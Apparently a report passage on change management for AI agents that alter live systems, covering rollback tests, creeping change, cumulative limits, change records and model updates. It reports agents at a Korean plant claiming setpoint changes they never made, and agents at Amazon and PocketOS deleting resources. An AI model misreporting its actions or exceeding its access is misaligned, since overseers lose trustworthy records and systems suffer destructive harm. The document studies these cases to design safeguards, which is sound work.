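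A compensating action can reduce some of this harm. Database designers developed the saga, a method that divides a long job into small steps and pairs each with an action that offsets it. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) adapts this method for agents. Suppose an agent reserves an item, charges the customer and then fails to book the delivery. The software refunds the charge and releases the item. It needs the payment and reservation numbers to do this, so it has to save them as it goes along. Even with the refund, the customer may have been short of money for a day.

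Holding back an irreversible action is better than compensating for it afterwards. *Cordon* (2026) puts outgoing actions such as messages in an outbox and releases them only after checking the job as a whole. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) similarly holds back irreversible actions until the software has confirmed that no earlier conflicting work can still arrive. This works for a receipt sent at the end of a job, but not for a message whose reply is needed for the next step.

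Sometimes the agent can't tell whether there is anything to undo. If a payment goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, the agent receives only an error. Paying again may charge the customer twice, and refunding a payment that never went through gives money away. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this problem in 12 business tasks. Two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, completed 79% of trials when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation was lost and the software simply repeated the command, they recovered in only 21% of the trials they could otherwise complete.

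The remedy was to label each command with a unique key so that the receiving service could recognise and ignore repeats. With this protection on every service, recovery rose to 97% and there were no duplicates. The models had not changed, so most of the improvement came from the services around them.

The key didn't help when a change with several steps failed partway through. In four such tasks, repeating the command never worked. Checking the state first had a recovery rate of 26%, and every success was in the same cloud task. In one of the other tasks, an interrupted operation had left a lock file behind, and the agent's software had no repair action for it. Sah and colleagues conclude that seeing the state isn't enough if the agent has no permitted way to fix it.

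### Would the agent have rolled back in time?

Working rollback is uncommon in research on agents that run continuously. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) counts only 27 works with any form of it, and that number combines three different things: correcting the agent's own memory, reversing a half-finished job, and undoing an effect on the outside world. For example, correcting a false memory does not recover a payment the agent made because of it.

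Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, argue that a safety test should check whether the agent would have rolled back a bad change in time. They propose making the same change to a simulated network's access rules 40 times, with a hidden fault in 20 of the runs. The agent must notice the fault during the trial stage and restore the service within 60 seconds.

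Bilal and colleagues give an example with invented results, in which an agent rolls back 18 of 20 bad changes and two of 20 good ones. Its overall rollback rate of 50% does not show whether it rolled back the right changes, since an agent that rolled back all 20 good changes and no bad ones would have the same rate. The researchers would instead report the percentage of bad changes rolled back (90%), the percentage of good changes rolled back unnecessarily (10%), how many rollbacks finished, and how long they took.

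The test included only 20 bad changes, so catching 18 is statistically consistent with a true detection rate of about 70% to 97%. Bad changes are also much rarer in practice than in the test. If 20 of a company's next 1,000 changes are bad, the same agent would correctly reverse 18 and needlessly reverse 98 good ones. Those extra reversals are tolerable if each returns a setting to the previous day's value, but not if other people's work has come to depend on the new value.

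A test of undoing a change should use the real recovery procedure. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about updates to agents themselves, noting that going back may require the old configuration, compatible versions of other programs and steps for converting stored data. An instruction to "restore the previous version" may omit all of these.

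### What reversibility can exempt from review

An operator can reasonably pre-approve a type of change for agents if noticing a problem and reversing the change would together take less time than the problem would take to cause serious harm. A change to a web page probably meets this condition if software can detect a faulty page in one minute and remove it in another. A change to a reactor's cooling valve does not if the reactor would overheat in 90 seconds, even if the agent can restore the valve's old setting at once.

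Bilal and colleagues similarly separate low-risk repairs, which have well-tested rollback, from high-risk ones, such as changes to a database's structure or broad policy changes. They want software to enforce this division because an agent might not follow a written instruction.

| Change | Can the agent skip individual review? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Send 5% of traffic to a spare copy of a website | Yes, if the copy holds no unique data | Software can quickly detect errors and send the traffic back |
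| Raise a capacity limit for a day | Yes, if the owner gets a warning before it expires | The old limit still works unless demand has grown |
| Delete a disk, with a 48-hour delay before erasure | Only if its users would notice within 48 hours | A missing payroll disk may go unnoticed until the end of the month |
| Switch off an alarm | No | Switching it back on doesn't undo a leak that nobody heard about |
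| Give the agent wider permissions | No | Withdrawing them doesn't reverse what the agent did with them |
| Email every customer | No | A correction can't make people forget the first message |

The changes to the alarm and the permissions are the easiest to misjudge because the agent can restore both settings in seconds, but the harm comes from what happens before it restores them.

The exemption should also lapse if nobody has tested the undo recently. A team that restored a backup in March may not be able to restore one in December, after nine months of other changes.

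## Small changes that add up

Nine months of other changes can spoil a backup even if reviewers were right to approve each one. A reviewer normally compares the system just before and just after a change. If the difference is small, the change looks safe, and nobody compares today's system with the one engineers originally showed to be safe.

Process-safety engineers call this creeping change. In *Creeping Changes*, Goff, Wilday and Holroyd (2015) define it as small changes that often go unnoticed but can add up to a significant one. They worked at the laboratory of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE inspectors had found that offshore oil and gas companies lacked adequate systems for dealing with creeping change. On one installation, the shelter meant to protect workers from fire had corroded so badly that it stood on blocks.

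One well-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. By 2006 there were about 40 fuel leaks a year, four times as many as in 1983. People had come to regard leaks as inevitable, and nobody tracked the trend. That September, leaked or overflowing fuel caught fire on a Nimrod over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

Some creeping change, such as a shelter rusting, happens without anyone deciding on it, but approved changes can also build up gradually. Goff and colleagues warn that changes from several MOC reviews can interact if nobody examines their effects carefully. This is the kind of creeping change an agent is most likely to cause, because each of its write actions is deliberate and may well have passed a check.

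### The branch pipe at Grangemouth

On 10 June 2000, operators at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland were starting up a catalytic cracker, a unit that turns heavy oil into motor fuel and other products. A three-inch branch pipe fractured at the bottom of a distillation column, and the leak caught fire within minutes. Nobody was injured, but a court later fined the refinery company £750,000. HSE's *Major Incident Investigation Report BP Grangemouth Scotland* (2003) traces the causes back to the 1950s.

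The original specification required a forged joint where the branch met the main pipe. Fitters used a different type, probably when they built the unit. Insulation then hid the joint, and nobody corrected the drawings. By October 1986, staff had disconnected the branch from a pumping system and removed a valve, which took away the branch's support and left it hanging from a single weld. In 1998, BP modified another part of the unit, which then became unreliable. Operators attempted 19 start-ups in the 11 weeks before the fire, and each one put new stresses on the pipework.

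The changes were not all harmless on their own. According to later modelling, the pipework's movements overstressed the joint once the valve had been removed, so a good review in 1986 might have stopped that change. But a reviewer who trusted the drawings would have done the calculation for the wrong joint. It is also unclear how much the start-ups contributed, because the metal showed signs of fatigue but investigators couldn't tell whether the cracks had grown slowly in normal running or quickly during start-ups and shutdowns.

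Vibration had broken a small instrument line on the main pipe in 1999, and staff had repaired it without finding out what caused the vibration. Operators saw the pipe shaking twice in May 2000, but the engineers responsible for the pipework didn't hear about it. HSE recommended regular reviews of each whole unit, covering its operating history, near misses, and hardware and software changes, and checking whether earlier risk assessments were still valid.

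### Workshops that look for creeping change

Updating a HAZOP for a whole site typically takes days or weeks. The Energy Institute's *Guidance on applying a creeping change hazard identification (CCHAZID) methodology* (2017) describes a hazard search that usually takes one day. Operators, maintenance workers, engineers and managers go through a list of prompts about equipment, processes, staff and ageing. They discuss what has changed, what it might lead to and who should follow it up.

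In *Development of a Creeping Change HAZID Methodology*, Goff and Holroyd (2017) tried this kind of workshop at three sites belonging to the energy company Centrica. At a gas-fired power station, they looked at an ageing steam system that staff were using more often than its designers had intended. A gas terminal had just updated its HAZOP, but the workshop there still found problems caused by recent fixes for other problems. At one of the sites, a study had stalled because the person doing it had moved to another post. The pilots show that a workshop can find overlooked problems, but they can't show whether it prevents accidents.

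A later version, which HSE developed with the energy company E.ON, covers the previous five years because staff could probably remember that far back. Holroyd, Chambers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Creeping Change Hazard Identification (CCHAZID) for Managing Major Accident Hazards* that the team didn't normally discuss changes that had gone through E.ON's MOC process any further. This saves time, but the team could easily miss approved changes that interact. The list of prompts partly makes up for this by including a question about whether many changes are concentrated in one part of the system. In the pilot, this question led the team to a waste heat recovery boiler. Every change to it had passed MOC, but there had been so many that the team wanted its HAZOP checked again.

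The same workshop discussed a heat detector that kept setting off false alarms. Staff had moved it further from a boiler on the manufacturer's advice, to a spot where it might no longer detect a real fire. An agent whose job includes quietening noisy alarms could make many changes like this.

Applying the method to agents is an inference, and the number of changes is much larger. An agent that makes 400 changes a day makes 730,000 in five years, far too many for a workshop to discuss. However, nobody would have to rely on memory, because a program could count the logged changes to each component and give the engineers a list of the ten that had changed most often.

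### The arithmetic

Suppose a rule lets an agent move a temperature setpoint (the temperature a controller tries to maintain) by up to one degree without a review. Twenty steps of 0.5 degrees in the same direction move it by 10 degrees, though each is within the limit. An agent told to save energy has a reason to keep moving the setpoint in one direction. If each step were equally likely to go up or down, many would cancel out, and the setpoint would typically end up about 2.2 degrees from where it started.

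Changes to different settings can also interact. A set of n changes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 changes contain 190. Most pairs probably don't interact, but a reviewer can't safely check only neighbouring equipment. HSE's *Plant modification / Change procedures* warns that a change may affect parts of the plant quite remote from it.

Each change may also be harmful by itself. If each has an independent 0.1% chance of doing harm, the chance that at least one of n changes does harm is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

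| Changes | Pairs that might interact | Chance of at least one harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 2% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 10% |
| 400 | 79,800 | 33% |
| 2,000 | 1,999,000 | 86% |

Independence means that harm from one change makes harm from the others no more or less likely. This is doubtful for a single agent, which may repeat the same misunderstanding in every job. Suppose the 400 changes are really 20 jobs, each repeating one edit on 20 servers, and each job has a 0.1% chance of being wrong on all 20. The average number of harmful changes is still 0.4, but the chance of any harm falls from 33% to 2%, and when harm does occur, it affects 20 servers at once. A long run without trouble is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an agent like this than for one whose mistakes are unrelated.

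The calculation also assumes that the risk stays at 0.1%, but earlier changes can use up a safety margin. In November 2020, the data service Kinesis failed in one region of Amazon's cloud. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) gives the trigger as "a relatively small addition of capacity". According to The Stack, the new capacity pushed every server in the group over its operating system's limit on threads, or parallel strands of work. Services that relied on Kinesis then had problems too. The same addition would presumably have been harmless when the group was smaller, so a reviewer needed to know how close the servers were to the limit.

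### Limits on the total at an air-drying plant

*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, October 2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents changed setpoints on a real plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, with limits on total change as well as on each step. The plant dries air for a test chamber with commercial equipment of the kind used in industrial dry rooms.

The agents could write to the plant by only one route. Software on that route checked each command in this order:

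1. Is the setpoint on the list allowed for this run?
2. Is the new value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person written to the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the absolute limits, the maximum step, the hourly and cumulative limits, and the waiting time between changes?

If a command passed, the software wrote the value and read it back from the plant. It logged every command, including those it refused.

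Joo and Kim first tested four models on nine tasks replayed from the plant's records. Adding a written description of the plant raised the share of trials in which the models avoided the most tempting mistake from about 60% to 80%, although the description largely contained the answers to some tasks. When the models could search the plant's operating journal, they did so in only four of 80 diagnosis trials. An agent that doesn't check the history won't notice that it is about to take the twentieth step in the same direction, so it makes sense for separate software to count the steps.

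In 14 live runs, the agents had to either slightly raise the humidity of the air leaving the chamber or slightly warm the chamber. The agent could change only one setpoint in each run and had to learn which one, and its limits, from the refusals. The agents reached the target in all eight humidity runs and four of the six temperature runs.

They sent 61 commands to the checking software, which refused 25. Fifteen of these named a setpoint that the run didn't allow. The other ten broke a limit on the amount of change:

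| Limit | What it stops | What can still get past it | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute range | A value outside the range | Drift within the range | 0 |
| Maximum step | One large jump | Twenty half-degree steps | 1 |
| Hourly total | Many steps in quick succession | The same steps spread over a week | 0 |
| Cumulative total | Slow drift in one setting | Small changes to several settings | 9 |
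| Waiting time | A second step before the first has had time to work | Effects slower than the wait | 0 |

The agents reached the limits, nearly always the cumulative one. In one temperature run, the agent kept asking for more after it had used up its total, and the run ended after five refusals in a row. Fourteen short runs are too few for the zeros to show that the other limits are unnecessary.

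The refusals also show how an agent's errors can repeat. Of the 15 commands for a forbidden setpoint, 11 were for the chilled-water temperature. The agents had a reason to request this change, because the plant's own documentation advises adjusting that setpoint together with the supply-air temperature. Any agent that reads this advice is likely to make the same request, so the 11 requests can't count as independent.

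The agents' own reports would have been an unreliable way to count changes. In at least four runs, agents reported setpoint changes that they hadn't made. In one of these, the agent sent no commands for over three hours while reporting five changes.

Waiting times matter here because the chamber responds slowly. It warms by only 0.15 to 0.2°C for each degree added to the supply air, with a time constant of about three hours. About 5% of the effect appears after ten minutes, 28% after an hour and 63% after three hours. An agent that checks after ten minutes and sees almost no change may add an unnecessary step.

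These figures also make some of the successes harder to interpret. The cumulative limit was 3°C, so the supply air should have warmed the chamber by less than 0.2°C in the first hour. Yet in the four successful temperature runs, the chamber warmed by at least 0.3°C in about an hour. Either the figures are rough or something else was warming the chamber.

At the end of each run, the software restored the original setpoint. In ordinary use, the operator would have to decide where to start counting toward the cumulative limit. If the count restarts with each job, ten jobs could each move the same setpoint by 3°C, for a total of 30°C. Counting from the approved baseline prevents this. A limit on distance from the baseline still allows an agent to move a setting back and forth all day, so equipment that wears out may need a second limit on total movement.

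### Comparing, reviewing and pausing

Software can compare a system's live settings with its baseline every night and list the differences, whoever made the changes. This works only if the baseline stays fixed between reviews. Suppose a setpoint drifts by half a degree a week. If the software accepts each week's value as the new baseline, it will never report a difference of more than half a degree. If it keeps the original baseline, it will report 10 degrees after 20 weeks. Somebody also has to check that the baseline is accurate. At Grangemouth, the drawings had been wrong since the 1950s.

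Some warning signs are events rather than settings. In *Learning from creeping changes*, Gyenes (2020) suggests tracking how often a plant's safety-critical equipment has to act, and thinks this would have revealed the growing number of start-ups at Grangemouth. Counting fuel leaks would have revealed a similar trend on the Nimrod.

A full review can be due after a certain amount of change instead of on a fixed date. E.ON plans to repeat its workshops every five years, but Goff and Holroyd also suggest holding one early if a site has had many changes. For an agent, the trigger could be 50 lasting changes to one service, or any setting that has used up half its permitted range. Lasting changes are a better measure than write actions, since an agent that adds servers every morning and removes them every evening leaves nothing new to review. The reviewers should assess the system as it now is,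 as E.ON's team proposed for the boiler, and approve it as the new baseline only if they find it safe.

Operators can also stop making changes when too much is going wrong. In site reliability engineering, Google's approach to running online services, a team agrees on an error budget, which is the amount of failure it will accept. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, a million requests may include 1,000 failures. In the example in Real Python's *error budget*, 420 requests have failed, so the service has used 42% of its budget.

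If a service exceeds its error budget over four weeks, Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* halts all changes except security fixes and those for the most urgent problems. The policy states that the halt is meant to let teams focus on reliability, not to punish them. This helps when small changes add up, because the halt applies even if nobody knows which change is to blame. For example, twenty changes that each cause 60 failures would together exceed a budget of 1,000 failures.

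A pause also creates risk. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep working during a freeze, their changes pile up and some releases will almost inevitably break when it ends. In one of its worked scenarios, an unexplained outage leads to a pause of about three weeks. An agent that made 400 proposals a day would have more than 8,000 waiting by the end. It would be safer to delete them and have the agent reassess the system, and this would waste much less effort than throwing away a developer's work.

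An error budget is a poor safeguard where the first failure could be a disaster. Counting fires at Grangemouth would have given no warning before the branch pipe fractured. But a plant could set a budget for warning signs, such as failed start-ups. A rule to stop the unit and investigate after five of them would have applied well before the nineteenth attempt.

### Several agents or people at once

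Two agents can each make a correct change and together produce a wrong result. Suppose a database allows 200 connections, and agent A needs 50 more while agent B needs 100 more. Both read the value 200, then A writes 250 and B writes 300. The limit should be 350, but B has overwritten A's change. Agents can also correct the same problem twice. If a room is two degrees too cold and each agent raises the temperature by two degrees, the room ends up two degrees too warm.

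Limiting each agent doesn't solve this, since five agents that may each move a setpoint by 3°C could together move it by 15°C. The limit has to apply to the setpoint and count all changes to it, including those people make. At the Korean plant, operators could also change setpoints through separate control software, and one of the replayed tasks was based on a real series of changes made from outside the agents' server. The safety software checked whether a person had recently changed the plant's settings, but nobody did during the live runs, so those runs didn't test the check.

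With a lock on the setting, B has to wait until A has finished, then reads 250 and correctly writes 250 + 100 = 350. The disadvantage is that waiting limits the number of changes. If 400 changes a day each hold a lock for five minutes, they need 33 hours of lock time, so a single lock for the whole system can't keep up. Ten locks on separate parts would each be in use for a little over three hours a day if the work were spread evenly. But if each change to a slow process has to hold its lock for three hours, until most of its effect is visible, each part can take only eight changes a day.

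Agents can also block each other if one locks the database and waits for the network while another does the reverse. Requiring every agent to take the locks in the same order prevents this. Each lock also needs an operator override and an expiry time in case its holder crashes.

Instead of using a lock, the system can give each setting a version number and refuse a write if the version has changed since the agent read it. B's first attempt would then fail, and B would have to reread the value and recalculate. This works well when conflicts are rare, but when many agents try to change the same setting, they may spend much of their time repeating work.

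The simplest arrangement is a single writer, a program that receives every proposal and makes all the changes. It can count the total and check proposals against each other before it acts. But if it fails, nobody can make any changes, including the one needed to repair it. People therefore need a separate way to make emergency changes, and the writer has to take those changes into account when it restarts.

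A lock or a single writer puts changes in order, but the changes can still be incompatible. For example, if one agent raises the temperature of the cooling water and another then reduces its flow, only the limit on cooling capacity stops the second change.

### When small steps are safer

Software engineers could reasonably reply that small changes are the solution. If a service breaks after one small change, they know where to look and what to reverse, whereas a large release leaves them with many possible causes. DORA's findings on batch size and Google Cloud's experience with change freezes both support this.

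The reply holds when the effect of each step appears before the next one, a person or a system measures that effect, and the step can still be reversed. Suppose a process starts to go wrong once a setpoint has moved 6 degrees. An agent that moves it 0.5 degrees at a time, waiting for the full effect and checking after each step, will find the problem at about the twelfth step. A single move of 10 degrees would go well past the point where the trouble starts.

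Much of this advantage disappears without the wait. If the process has a time constant of three hours and the agent takes a step every ten minutes, it finishes all 20 steps in a little over three hours. Ten minutes after the last step, the process shows only about 40% of the eventual effect. The measurements therefore look like those for a 4-degree change, although the setpoint has moved by 10 degrees.

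Small steps also give little warning when harm begins suddenly, as it did when the Kinesis servers exceeded their thread limit. The operator needs to measure how much margin is left before such a limit, because the service may work normally until it reaches it.

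## Records, responsibility and changes to the agent itself

If an engineer measures how close the servers are to a limit, the figure helps with later changes only if it is recorded where the next person or agent will look for it. MOC ends with staff correcting the drawings, rewriting the procedures and training the people who work with the equipment, because whoever makes the next decision relies on all three. At Grangemouth nobody corrected the drawings, so even a careful reviewer could have analysed the wrong joint.

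Agents probably depend on documents more than people do. An operator who missed the training may still remember seeing fitters change a valve. An agent usually starts a job with only its instructions, any notes from earlier jobs and whatever it looks up, so correcting a document is also the main way to retrain it. Somebody has to remove the old document too, because a search may find either version.

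### The outdated wiki at Amazon

Amazon's retail website had a series of outages in early March 2026, one of which stopped shoppers from checking out for nearly six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* drew on a briefing note for a meeting about the outages. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each affected a lot at once, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. According to Roytburg, the newspaper later reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

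Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It says that in that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg quotes the statement with "an agent" in place of "an AI tool". Amazon says its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have, and that it has since updated its guidance. It also says the Financial Times has corrected some of the newspaper's first claims.

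The two accounts also differ on approvals. According to the newspaper, the note required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. But NDTV, citing Business Insider's account of internal documents, reports a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems, in which two people must review each code change and engineers must document it in an internal tool. The denial is consistent with the reset if the reset covers all changes, whether people or AI wrote them.

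The same documents link an outage on 2 March, which lost 120,000 orders, partly to Amazon's AI assistant Q. This was probably the wiki incident, since Amazon says that only one incident involved AI. Another outage on 5 March lost 6.3 million orders after somebody deployed a change without formal documentation and approval. This was an ordinary failure of change management, and AI had no known part in it.

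Amazon calls the cause of the wiki incident "unrelated to AI", which is partly right, because an outdated page can mislead a person too. However, an engineer who opens the page can see when it was last edited and may know that the service has changed since then. An AI tool's answer lacks these clues unless it includes the page and its date. The word "inferred" also suggests that the advice may not have been on the page.

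A company could give every page an owner and a last-checked date, and have its tools show both alongside any advice. When anyone changes a component, software could also flag the pages that mention it. This would miss pages that describe the component without naming it, so owners would still have to read their pages now and then.

### What a record of a change should hold

A plant's MOC file records what changed and who approved it. For an agent's change, an operator also needs to know what the agent was looking at and which version of the agent made the change. The record contents below are inferred from MOC and from past agent failures. In the invented example, an agent raises a memory limit.

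| Entry | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Request | On-call engineer: "Stop the payment service crashing" | Judging whether the agent kept to the job |
| State observed | 3.9 of 4 GB in use at 14.02; help page last checked in May | Finding a stale or mistaken fact |
| Exact change | Limit raised from 4 to 6 GB on 200 servers | Reversing it |
| Approval | Who approved it, when, and under what conditions | Finding out who accepted the risk |
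| Result | Crashes fell from 12 an hour to none over two hours | Checking that it worked |
| Expiry | 30 days; the payments team is the owner | Removing or renewing it |
| Versions | The exact model, instructions and tools | Repeating the agent's work |

The last entry, the version of the agent that made the change, has no close equivalent in a plant. If an agent makes a bad change in March and the company switches models in April, asking the April model to do the same job shows little about what went wrong. Recording the version also helps engineers find related mistakes. If they discover that one version confuses megabytes with gigabytes, they can list every other change that version made and check those first.

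Records of an agent's intermediate steps are also useful. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent at Anthropic that kept missing information users could easily find. The team couldn't tell whether the agent was searching badly, choosing poor sources or running into broken tools. They found the failures only after adding a detailed log of what the agent did.

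An agent's own explanation can't replace such a log. At the Korean air-drying plant, agents reported changes they had never made. The entries for the change and its result should therefore come from the software that carries out the command and from the service's own monitoring, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit them. Even an agent that reports the facts honestly may give the wrong reason for what it did, as the agent at PocketOS may have done.

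The explanation is still useful as a hypothesis to test. Suppose an agent attributes a bad change to an outdated page. Engineers can rerun the job on a copy of the system, 20 times with the old page and 20 times with a corrected one. They need many runs because a model can respond differently to the same request. If the agent makes the bad change 14 times with the old page and once with the corrected one, the page was probably at fault. If it makes the change about equally often with both, the cause is probably something else. Engineers need the recorded state and versions to set up this test.

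### Keeping operators informed

OSHA's rule requires employers to inform affected workers of a change before start-up. With 400 changes a day, sending a message about each one would technically inform everyone, but few people would read the messages.

A list of what is different now is much shorter than a list of everything that happened. Suppose an agent takes 400 write actions to complete 60 jobs, and 45 of those jobs leave no lasting change, such as adding servers in the morning and removing them at night. Of the 15 lasting changes, perhaps three affect the payments team. An engineer on that team can start a shift by reading three lines, each with the old value, the new value and the expiry date. The other changes stay in the log. When an alarm sounds for a component, software can show the recent changes made to that component and to anything it depends on. A change that weakens an alarm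 or a backup should go directly to a person, who should have to acknowledge it.

Managing these changes requires a map of dependencies. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP03 Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* recommends one that links agents to business processes, so that an agent's owner is told when a process the agent relies on has changed.

Short lists are reliable only if the records behind them are accurate. At Geismar, the hazard team relied on a record of seals, some of which were missing. Somebody on each shift could pick one change at random and compare its full record with the live system. With three shifts a day, that is 90 checks in 30 days. If 2% of the records are wrong, the chance of finding at least one bad record is 84% (1 − 0.98⁹⁰). The check would take perhaps 15 minutes a shift and would keep people in the habit of looking at the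 system itself.

### Who answers for a change

After a bad change, the engineer who set the task, the company that runs the agent and the supplier that built it can each blame one of the others. Amazon was both operator and supplier when its agent Kiro deleted part of its cloud service. The company told The Stack that the outage was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

There is a good argument for this view. A company fully controls permissions but only partly controls what a model decides, so it makes sense to fix permissions first. A narrower role would have prevented the deletion whatever Kiro had decided to do. But "user error" is an odd name for the problem. If the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, somebody at Amazon had granted them, so Amazon is at least as responsible as the engineer.

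Critics think Amazon is protecting its product. Corey Quinn points out in Last Week in AWS's *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon doesn't normally publish rebuttals about ordinary outages, but published two within three weeks once newspapers mentioned AI. He also objects that mandatory peer review needs the kind of staff Amazon has been laying off, though Amazon disputes that job cuts caused more outages. Quinn's points are reasonable evidence about Amazon's motives but weak evidence about what caused the deletion.

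A stronger objection is that there was no peer review, which Amazon made mandatory only afterwards, as The Decoder points out. An Amazon employee called the outages "entirely foreseeable". If they were, letting an agent with broad access act alone was the company's decision as much as the engineer's.

The deletion at PocketOS involved even more parties. PocketOS had left a token for its whole account in a file, Railway's older route erased disks without a delay, and Cursor and Anthropic supplied an agent that guessed. Fixing any one of these would probably have prevented most of the harm, so naming one as "the cause" is partly a decision about who should pay for the fix. It makes more sense to hold each party responsible for the safeguards it could have changed.

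California's AB 316, which the governor signed in October 2025, bars defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025). Defendants may still dispute causation and foreseeability, and may argue that somebody else was partly at fault, according to a machine-written summary, AGORA's *California AB 316*. A company could therefore still blame a supplier's poor default settings, and the courts would divide the blame among the people and companies involved.

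In a chemical plant, OSHA's rule makes the employer responsible for managing changes, whoever supplied the software. It helps to name one person to answer for each type of change before an agent makes any. That person needs the time to check the changes and the authority to stop them. An engineer can't fairly answer for 400 proposals they never read just because a system attached their name to them.

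### Texas City and changes to the staff

On 23 March 2005, operators starting up a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. Relief valves opened and sent the liquid to a drum with a stack open to the air. The liquid shot out of the top of the stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead were in or around contractors' trailers that BP had placed near the unit.

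Both equipment and organisational problems contributed to the explosion. According to the CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, budget cuts had affected training, fire drills and maintenance shutdowns. Some employees in key roles had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row. The refinery had not carried out MOC reviews for its budget cuts, staff reductions or reorganisations, and the CSB concluded that the disaster would have been less likely if it had.

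In March 2007 the board asked OSHA to require MOC for organisational changes that may affect process safety, including reorganisations, mergers, changes in staffing levels or experience, and policy changes such as budget cuts. A 2002 survey had found that only 44% of chemical companies included organisational change in their MOC programmes.

OSHA replied that its rule already covered such changes and offered to send its regional administrators a memorandum. The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) explains that the board rejected this response because a memorandum is less permanent than an amended rule. The board also worried that employers could successfully challenge OSHA's reading because the rule's text doesn't give them fair warning of it. In March 2025, this recommendation was the only one of the board's 26 Texas City recommendations still open, with the status "Open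 – Unacceptable Response".

The CSB's reasoning is persuasive, although a review might not have prevented the cut to the training budget if the managers who wanted the cut had also approved the review. How a plant responds to problems depends partly on its people. If half of an experienced crew leaves, the plant may respond differently the next time a tower starts to overfill, even though the equipment is unchanged and the drawings are still correct.

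### Replacing a model, prompt, tool or permission

An operator who replaces an agent's model makes a similar change. The cloud service stays the same, but the model that decides how to repair it is different. The old model may have always checked for a recent backup before restarting a database, though nobody had told it to. If the new one doesn't, no instruction will have changed, so there will be no edit for anyone to notice. Applying the CSB's recommendation to agents is an inference, and the comparison with staff is imperfect.

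| Update | Similar change among staff | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| New model | A new crew replaces an experienced one | The operator can test it on thousands of past cases first, but may switch every copy of the agent overnight |
| New prompt (the agent's standing instructions) | A new company policy | Staff often keep their old habits for a while, whereas an agent may change its behaviour on the next job |
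| New tool | New equipment | The agent can start using it at once, for jobs that nobody had in mind |
| Wider permission | A promotion | Companies rarely promote people by accident, but a token left in a file can widen an agent's access |

Undoing the change is also easier with an agent. An operator can switch back to the old model as long as the supplier still offers it, but may not be able to rehire a retired engineer. But a departing engineer can spend a month explaining the plant's peculiarities to a successor, while a model can't be relied on to list its own useful habits, so the operator has to discover them through tests.

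A newer model shouldn't count as a replacement in kind, which would exempt it from management of change. That exemption requires the replacement to meet a design specification, and an agent's behaviour rarely has one. The closest substitute is a set of tests that the old model passed, but it covers only the behaviours someone thought to test.

The AWS guidance classifies updates by technical scope (a change to a prompt, a tool, a model or the whole design) and by business impact (none, minor, significant or affecting legal compliance). Together, these determine which approvals, documents and tests an update needs. A new tool with compliance implications gets a full review, while a change of wording with no business impact goes through quickly. AWS also suggests reviewing regularly, for example every three months, whether the agent still fits the work.

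This is a sensible way to limit reviews, but someone has to know in advance how a change of wording will affect the agent. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, a note naming the hazard prevented nearly all the harm by one model. Somebody tidying a long prompt could delete a note like that and call it a change of wording. It would be safer to run the tests after every edit and use the classification only to decide who needs to look at the results.

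Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on building and maintaining agents. They warn that changes to prompts, models or interfaces can affect behaviour that people had already accepted. Testing made up the largest share of this research, but evidence from sustained operation was more limited. Anthropic's research agent runs long jobs, so an update could arrive in the middle of one. The team ran the old and new versions side by side and gradually moved work to the new one. For an agent that changes live systems, this avoids having one version plan a repair and another finish it.

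### Updates that an agent writes for itself

Some agents rewrite their own prompts, notes and tool settings as they learn from earlier jobs. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* proposes a scheme with four stages for deciding whether such an update should become permanent:

1. **Frozen candidate.** The agent proposes an update, and after that nobody may adjust it, including the agent.
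2. **Audit.** A separate process tests the candidate on fresh tasks. It must improve at least one chosen measure by a worthwhile amount, and it must not make any protected ability worse than a fixed reference version by more than a set margin. It must also pass every mandatory check, such as limits on its permissions, and a high score can't make up for failing one.
3. **Limited trial.** The candidate does a small share of the real work, with limits on its users, tools, time or number of actions. An agent that alters records may only be allowed to propose actions at this stage.
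4. **Commitment.** If the trial meets criteria set in advance, the update becomes permanent. Otherwise the operator restores the old version and takes any compensating actions.

The audit allows for the possibility that the evaluator, which may itself be an AI model, overrates the new version. An update can change the agent's style in a way that the evaluator likes without making its work any better. So on a second sample of tasks, the audit compares the evaluator's scores with those from a more trusted method, such as a panel of people. It then calculates a cautious estimate:

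cautious gain = measured gain − estimated overrating − allowance for chance

The allowance for chance grows with each candidate, because an agent that keeps trying would otherwise eventually get a bad update through by luck. The allowance is about 0.13 for the first candidate and 0.18 for the tenth, given scores from 0 to 1, one target measure, one protected ability, 5,000 tasks in each sample and a 5% overall risk of error.

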